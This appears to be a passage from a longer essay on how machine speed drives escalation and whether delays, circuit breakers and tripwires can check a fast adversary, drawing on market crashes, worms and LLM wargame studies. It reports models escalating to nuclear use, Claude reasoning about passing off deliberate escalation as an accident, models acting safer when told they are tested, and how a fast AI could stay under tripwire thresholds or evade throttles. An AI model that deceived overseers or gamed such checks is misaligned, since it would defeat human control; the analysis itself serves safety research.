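Two automated systems can cause trouble together even if neither is faulty. In April 2011 the price of a textbook on the genetics of flies reached more than $23 million on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen found that two sellers' programs were each basing their price on the other's. Once a day, the first program set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper. The second probably did not own a copy and was charging enough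 to buy one if it got an order. Each rule was reasonable, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent a day.

At that rate, a $100 book takes 52 days to reach $23.7 million. If the programs had responded every second, it would have taken 52 seconds. The price rose because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one, and it would have fallen if the product had been less than one. Speed didn't affect whether the price rose, but it determined how long people had to notice and step in.

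Two armed forces that each answer an incident with something slightly stronger are in the same position. Trading programs that reacted to one another contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash, and some military writers fear a "flash war" that begins in a similar way. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a warning from Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, about the risks when algorithms move faster than people can deliberate. It also summarises experimental evidence from the political scientist Michael Horowitz and his colleagues that automation may make nuclear threats more credible, because it leaves people with less control over whether to carry them out. A government might therefore give up control deliberately to make its threats credible, and would then be unable to stop after a false alarm.

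RAND, an American research institute, explored these dangers in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), which included a wargame about a conventional conflict. Human players commanded both crewed and autonomous systems. They could choose how much freedom to give their machines, and they used the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation. The study also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

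Letting drones fire without permission is a worrying way for a player to look more determined, because it also makes the next accident more dangerous. The findings come from one exploratory game, so they show a plausible way for speed to cause escalation but not how often it would.

### Acting on a prediction

In the War Room article *Untying the OODA Loop* (2026), Sam White of the US Army War College argues that armed forces are replacing Boyd's loop in stages. First, software merges observation and orientation into one act of recognition, as when an F-35 combines its sensor data into one picture on the pilot's visor. Next, it anticipates what the enemy will do. Finally, it acts as soon as its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold someone set beforehand. White calls this last stage "predict-act" and warns that such a system can predict what will happen without understanding why.

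This confidence level works like the threshold in the psychologists' models, and an enemy can exploit it. In the column example, five consecutive reports that the column is heading north make the commander 98.6 per cent sure. If the enemy has sent all five, the commander reaches this level of confidence in a false conclusion in 50 minutes. White expects opponents to feed false signals to sensors to provoke a pre-emptive move that suits them. He also points out that models trained on past data may miss something new, which a creative enemy can use to hide its actions.

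White cites automated air defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome as examples of systems that already work like this. An enemy commander's intentions are much harder to predict than a missile's path, and the commander may be trying to mislead the system. White therefore wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and to accept less certainty when survival depends on speed.

White's account of what goes missing needs some adjustment. Boyd's 1995 drawing already allowed for action without a separate decision. A reader of the article argues that the confidence score is "calcified history", the product of data, labels and choices from months or years before. On this view, the machine still has an orientation, but an old one that it cannot revise during the fight. This seems right, and it explains why deception works. Komincz, for example, beat AlphaStar by finding a response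 that the program would keep repeating.

### Language models in simulated crises

Payne ran 21 simulated crises in which the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in between 64 and 86 per cent of its games. No model ever made a concession, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

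Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one and told only that model. At least one such accident happened in 86 per cent of the games. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited", and an accident turned it into all-out war. GPT-5.2 mostly held back in open-ended games and lost them all. It escalated much further in games with a deadline and won 75 per cent of them. The two sets of games had different scenarios, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

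Other researchers doubt that the models themselves are the cause. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, report that their AI players kept finding ways out of a border crisis until one side was given an explicit goal to settle the dispute on its own terms, and that side then used nuclear weapons. The study had only a few runs, and its players could invent moves instead of picking from a list, so League and Dawson could not identify which difference mattered.

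The models' answers also depend on things that should be irrelevant. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each question five times to each of eight models. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions about escalation. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of responses, far less often than in Payne's games. However, they could not ask for more information, as a careful adviser often would.

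Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was about 21, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. A model that recognises a simulation as a test may therefore look safer than it would be in use.

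These experiments don't measure the effect of speed, because they proceed by turns or single questions and a model gains nothing by answering sooner. They are evidence about the judgement a fast system might apply many times a second, and judgement this unstable would be dangerous at that pace. The models in Payne's games are also well behind today's best.

More reasoning does not reliably lead to better decisions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a board-game scenario where they could destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs. When also told to do all its thinking and analysis in English, it launched in 93 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when told to think in Japanese instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*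 (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than the amount. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) told a small model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before each move, which lowered its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by 48 per cent. They tested only one model, but the results suggest that careless set-up causes some of the aggression in these games.

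### What a more capable mind would avoid

Knight's software could not detect that it was doing something absurd, but the machine in the AI-risk argument presumably could. At 10,000 times human speed, it would have had the equivalent of 20 months to think between the first e-mail and the opening of the market an hour and a half later, enough to read 97 e-mails, find the server that the technician had missed and test the old code. Knight's loss came from poor design, though, and preventing such errors does not require superhuman thinking. A second technician or a working limit might have prevented most of Knight's loss, and the booksellers needed only to set a maximum price.

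A capable machine could also foresee that a hasty action might go wrong, check its reasoning and raise its threshold for acting when the evidence was thin. This is a good reason to doubt that fast machines will defeat themselves. But a machine that waits for evidence from the outside world loses much of its speed advantage, because the column keeps moving during the 48 minutes it takes to find out where the column is going.

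Some decisions must be made before more evidence arrives. Suppose a radar picks up what may be a missile, ten minutes from impact, and the data make it 80 per cent likely that the missile is real. A machine that must decide whether to shoot back before impact has 69 subjective days to think. Even after it has learned all it can from the data, firing will still be wrong in one out of five such cases. It can't know whether the missile is real, but it can choose the less harmful mistake or look for a response that it can undo.

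Accidents are also hard for an opponent to distinguish from deliberate attacks, because the side that fired can claim a mistake either way. In Payne's games, Claude even reasoned that it could use an accident its opponent didn't know about as cover for a deliberate escalation. A more intelligent opponent would be better at judging which explanation was likelier, but it might have to respond before it could be sure, unless the two sides had arranged a way to verify such claims.

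When both sides are fast and whoever strikes first will win, even a careful machine has reason to act on less evidence, because its opponent may strike before it can gather more. A machine facing only humans is under less pressure. Humans need hours or days to decide, so the machine can use some of that time to gather evidence and still act first. It would be most vulnerable if its plan depended on staying hidden, because it would have to guess what people had already noticed, and testing the guess might give it away.

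## Speed bumps, circuit breakers and tripwires

People who can't keep up with a fast opponent can try to make it wait. A speed bump briefly delays actions to remove the benefit of being slightly faster. A circuit breaker halts activity automatically when a measured quantity, such as the fall in a share index, crosses a threshold. A tripwire is a detector that sets off a response people chose in advance. Stock exchanges have used delays and halts on fast traders for years, so there is some evidence of how well these two measures work.

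### A coil of fibre

The American stock exchange IEX delays every incoming message by 350 microseconds, mostly by sending it through a coil of optical fibre about 60 kilometres long. Since the delay is the same for every trader, the fastest trader's message still arrives first. The delay helps because IEX receives other exchanges' prices without it.

IEX's *Breaking Down M-Peg and D-Peg* describes an investor with a pegged order on IEX, which offers to buy at the best buying price in the market, currently $10.00. That price falls to $9.99 on another exchange. A fast trader notices and sends IEX an order to sell to the investor at the old price. While the order is delayed in the coil, IEX reads the new price and lowers the investor's offer to $9.99, which saves the investor a cent a share.

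The delay doesn't protect an order at a fixed price, because its owner has to cancel it and the cancellation goes through the same coil as the fast trader's order. The SEC pointed this out in 2020 and added that the delay alone did nothing for orders that IEX displayed publicly.

Traders can also get round the delay by predicting a price change. The best price often disappears gradually, as one exchange after another runs out of offers at that price. A trader who sees the first few exchanges run out can act before the official price moves. IEX (2017) explained that such predictions can come milliseconds before the change, and that a delay long enough to stop them would be impractical. IEX wrote its own prediction program, the Signal, which only has to make the same prediction within 350 microseconds of the trader.

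When IEX proposed using the Signal to protect displayed orders, it reported that the Signal was on for 0.02 per cent of the trading day, or about five seconds. Yet 24 per cent of the exchange's displayed trading took place in those seconds. The delay gives IEX a head start, but IEX still has to predict nearly as well as the traders.

There is less evidence on how the delay affects the wider market. IEX cites research by Edwin Hu, an SEC economist, who found that after IEX became a full exchange in 2016, trading conditions improved for the shares that had traded there most, and prices in general reflected new information better. IEX has an interest in publicising this result. The research also covers IEX's whole design, so it can't show the effect of the delay alone. Aldrich and Friedman (2017) mention in *Order protection through delayed messaging* that a rival exchange, NYSE American, had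 adopted the same delay. The exchange dropped it about two years later.

### Auctions every tenth of a second

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, by Cramton, Budish and Shim, proposes a more thorough remedy. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and match them all at once at a single price.

In the earlier race, the market maker sold shares worth £10.03 for £10.01 because its cancellation arrived 7 microseconds late. With batch auctions, it would lose the shares only if an interval ended after the rival's order arrived but before the cancellation did. The gap between them is 7 microseconds in an interval of 100,000, so this would happen about once in 14,000 races. Even then, several firms would probably want the shares and have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards £10.03. The slides *A Market Design Perspective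 HFT Debate* describe this as replacing competition on speed with competition on price.

An ordinary investor would wait a twentieth of a second on average. Aquilina and colleagues predict that ending such races would cut trading costs by 17 per cent, but their data come from continuous trading, and few exchanges have tried batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020. Many exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to remove the advantage of speed.

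### The American rules in 2026

American rules currently support IEX's delay. An exchange generally may not trade at a worse price than one that another exchange is displaying and can fill automatically. In 2016 the SEC decided that delays under a millisecond were too short to matter (as explained by the law firm Parker Poe, 2016), so this rule protects IEX's prices too.

In September 2025 the SEC also approved IEX Options, a new exchange with the same delay. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, challenged the approval in court. Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026) quotes the firm's lawyer, who argued that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants". The court rejected the challenge on 29 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026).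 The court accepted that the delay and the price-updating software work together, according to the part of its opinion in Markets Media's *Appeals Court Denies Citadel’s Petition Against IEX Options* (2026). In October the clearing house OCC (2026) announced that it would settle the new exchange's trades.

IEX may soon lose some of this support. On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the rule that requires respecting better prices on other exchanges (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). Changes could come in early 2027, according to *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026). Traders who dislike the delay would then find it easier to ignore IEX and trade elsewhere.

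### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traces the collapse to the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report at length.

At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to each other. According to the official report, in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This extra volume made the program sell faster.

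By 2:45 p.m. the contract had fallen 5.1 per cent and offers to buy had dropped to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reports that the last 6 points of the fall took 5 milliseconds and only about 400 contracts. The exchange's software detected that waiting orders were about to set off a chain of further falls, and at 2:45:28 it stopped trading for five seconds. The contract reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

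The market recovered after the pause even though the mutual fund's program kept selling. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was rising. This suggests that the pause helped, though the recovery may have been about to happen anyway. During the pause, buyers could see an unusually low price and enter orders before anyone could push it lower. A CFTC presentation, which FIA's *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting* summarises, found that the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal.

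Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency firms did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. They recommend short pauses that end in an auction. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked, but it warned that five seconds might not be enough after a big news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

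A pause on one exchange doesn't stop trading on the others. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trading in a falling share, and that afternoon it applied the rule to Accenture, a consulting firm. According to CME Group, orders then went to exchanges that had not slowed trading and had few buyers. About two minutes later, an Accenture share sold for one cent.

### Stopping the whole market

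The United States has had circuit breakers for its entire stock market since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the thresholds changed. In October 1997 the breaker stopped trading after a fall of only 4.5 per cent, then closed the market for the day at about 7 per cent. Officials thought this far too sensitive and raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The index fell about 9 per cent in the Flash Crash of 2010, which was not enough to trigger the breaker.

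Under rules dating from 2012, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Trading stopped | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
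| 12th | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16th | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18th | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Working Group found that prices became less volatile after each halt, and that every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt ending. It concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without halts. The market kept falling after each halt, as would be expected if investors had good reasons to sell.

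The futures exchange was not connected to the automatic signal, so its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand, about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts changed hands in the four gaps. A one-minute gap would give an opponent running at 10,000 times human speed the equivalent of about a week to think.

South Korea had a similar experience on 5 August 2024, when its main index fell 8 per cent and its circuit breaker stopped trading for 20 minutes. The index fell further after the halt, closed 8.8 per cent down and regained more than 3 per cent the next day. Breakers can also stop trading by mistake. In June 2024 a software fault in the American system that calculates price limits for individual shares halted trading in about 40 of them.

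### Rushing to get out before a halt

A circuit breaker could cause the panic it is meant to prevent. Suppose shares have fallen 6 per cent and trading will stop for the day at 7. An investor who may need cash tomorrow has reason to sell now, and every such sale pushes prices closer to the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In the most famous case, China introduced a circuit breaker on 4 January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits that day. After the halt, the fall grew from 5 per cent to 7 in about two minutes, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). On 7 January the market closed after 13 minutes of trading, and the authorities suspended the breaker that night, as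 Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) reports. A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), said the breaker was not the main reason for the fall but had done more harm than good.

Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. But researchers disagree about whether there was a magnet effect, and it is hard to tell from two days of data whether investors feared the halt or a crash. China also limits how far each share's price can move in a day. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* reports that on days when a share reaches its upper limit, buying by large investors speeds up the price rise.

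In America, the Working Group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back, and on the four halt days it never reached the second threshold. This is not much evidence either, especially as the halt on the 16th came a second after the market opened, so nobody had time to rush. But the American design gives investors less reason to hurry, because they can sell again after 15 minutes and the next threshold is another 6 percentage points away. China's thresholds were only 2 points apart, and once the second was crossed nobody could sell until the next day. The American breaker of 1997 had much the same fault, and regulators thought this might have added to the selling.

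An intelligent opponent has the same incentive as the frightened investor. If it knows that a response begins once it controls 100 computers, it may stop at 99, or prepare quietly and then take a million within a second.

### Slowing down a worm

Worms like Slammer spread too fast for people to stop, so engineers looked for automatic defences. In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed limiting how often a computer could connect to machines it had not recently contacted. An ordinary desktop computer seldom contacts more than one new machine a second, while an infected one may try hundreds or thousands. Williamson's throttle lets connections to familiar machines through at once and queues the rest, releasing one a second. If the queue grows to, say, 100, the throttle suspends the program responsible.

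Early in the Slammer outbreak, an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second, which would have filled such a queue in a fortieth of a second. Even without the suspension, a limit of one attempt a second would have stretched the worm's doubling time from 8.5 seconds to more than nine hours. Many administrators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour.

The throttle works this well only if nearly every computer has it, because it slows the computer spreading the worm but doesn't protect the one under attack. If 90 per cent of vulnerable computers had throttles, infections among the rest would still double about every 85 seconds. At 99 per cent, they would double about every 14 minutes.

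Microsoft added a related limit to Windows XP in 2004, allowing only ten unfinished outgoing connections at once. It would not have stopped Slammer, which sent single packets without opening a connection. The limit slowed file-sharing programs, whose users passed around a patch to remove it, and Microsoft later turned it off by default.

A well-prepared attacker can also defeat a throttle without exceeding its limit. Slammer guessed addresses at random, so nearly all its attempts were wasted. Suppose an attacker had a list of 75,000 vulnerable machines and divided it among the copies of its worm. If each copy stayed within the limit by infecting one new machine a second, the total would double every second and reach 75,000 in about 17 seconds. An unthrottled computer checking 4,000 addresses a second could compile the list in under two weeks. A limit on action rate therefore works best against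 an attacker that wastes most of its actions, and an adversary that thinks faster is likely to waste fewer of them.

Nick Bostrom suggests tripwires for AI systems themselves, which would test a system for signs of dangerous activity and shut it down if any appeared.

### Holding a payment

Banks delay suspicious payments because stolen money is hard to recover once the thief has moved it on. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They can use the time to call the customer or consult the police.

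In February 2016 thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank carried out five and held the rest for review. It held them partly by luck, because the address of a branch in Manila contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. Another bank queried one of the other orders because of a misspelling, which saved a further $20 million, but the thieves still got $81 million.

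They had sent the orders on a Thursday evening, just before the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time officials in Dhaka understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York, and the following Monday was a public holiday in Manila. A one-day hold would have helped little if it had expired while everyone who could cancel the payments was at home.

A delay can fail even when everyone can see the pending action, as an attack on the cryptocurrency project Beanstalk showed. Its members voted on changes to its software, and an emergency change could not take effect until a day after it was proposed. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a malicious proposal, and nobody worked out what it would do during the one-day wait. The attacker then borrowed, for a single transaction, enough voting power to approve the proposal and took about $80 million.

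### Two keys

The American armed forces do not let anyone work alone with a nuclear weapon. In an underground missile control centre, two officers have to check that a launch order is authentic and then turn their keys together. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another control centre has to do the same.

The two-person rule takes very little time to follow, since the missiles are meant to leave within minutes of an order. It requires a second person to agree, which protects against one person who has gone mad, changed sides or made a mistake. It does not protect against a mistaken president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

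Two people are a better check than one only if they judge independently. In August 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles onto a bomber without noticing that they carried nuclear warheads, and the crew flew them to Louisiana. Several people should have checked the missiles, but each apparently trusted that somebody else had, and the warheads sat unguarded for much of a day and a half before anyone realised. Two officers may also make the same mistake if they read the same forged message. If an organisation replaces both officers with copies of one program, an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause the same error in the other.

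### When a delay is worth having

A delay helps the slower side under four conditions:

- The opponent has to go through it. Orders for Accenture shares simply went to another exchange.
- It starts in time. If an attack takes A minutes from the moment the alarm goes off and defenders need R minutes to stop it, the delay has to be longer than R − A. An alarm that goes off after the attack has finished is useless.
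- Somebody uses the time well, as Beanstalk's members did not.
- People can bear the cost. If holding a payment costs £5 in staff time and annoyance, and a fraud costs £5,000, a bank should hold payments only where more than one in a thousand is fraudulent.

An opponent can attack the last condition by setting off false alarms until people get tired of them and switch the alarm off.

### Fourteen hours in five seconds

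The main objection to using delays against a fast mind is that it can think while it waits. A speed bump or halt removes the advantage of reacting quickly, but gives the opponent more subjective time to think.

| Delay | Length | Thinking time at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's speed bump | 350 microseconds | 3.5 seconds |
| The pause in the Flash Crash | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| American market halt | 15 minutes | 104 days |
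| Extra hold on a British payment | 72 hours | 82 years |

The five-second pause in 2010 is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks. Buyers had programs ready to act during the pause, and no fast-thinking adversary was spending 14 subjective hours planning a second crash. A human defender could read a warning in five seconds but would hardly have time to understand it.

Even so, a halt often helps the defenders more than the extra thinking time helps the attacker. An attacker that chooses when to strike has usually already thought for as long as it wanted. If it spent a month preparing at 10,000 times human speed, it has done about 820 years of thinking. A 15-minute halt adds another 104 days, which will rarely change its plan much. The defenders may have learned of the attack a moment ago, so those 15 minutes let them do things they otherwise couldn't. The attacker gains more when it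 didn't expect the halt, because it then needs a new plan and has time to make one.

A delay can also keep the fast side from getting extra moves, much as taking turns does in chess. If each side has to give the other a chance to answer before moving again, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed still gets about a week to think for every minute its opponent has. The fast side will probably play better, but the slow side can answer each threat and may win if it started with a large enough advantage.

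How much the defenders gain from a pause depends on what they have to do during it. If they only have to carry out a simple step that the attacker cannot affect, such as unplugging a cable or moving money to another account, no amount of thinking will help the attacker once they finish. If they have to out-think the attacker, for example by finding the flaw it used before it finds another, a longer pause may make them worse off. The pause also has to stop the attacker from looking around and acting elsewhere, or the attacker will use the time to do both.

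A bank that holds a payment for a day and calls the customer needs only a yes or no. The thief can't change whether the customer asked for the payment, even if that day gives the thief 27 years to think. But in many frauds, the thief has already persuaded the customer to send the money and may have told them what to say when the bank calls. A fast adversary would probably spend much of its 27 years working out how to persuade and coach the customer.
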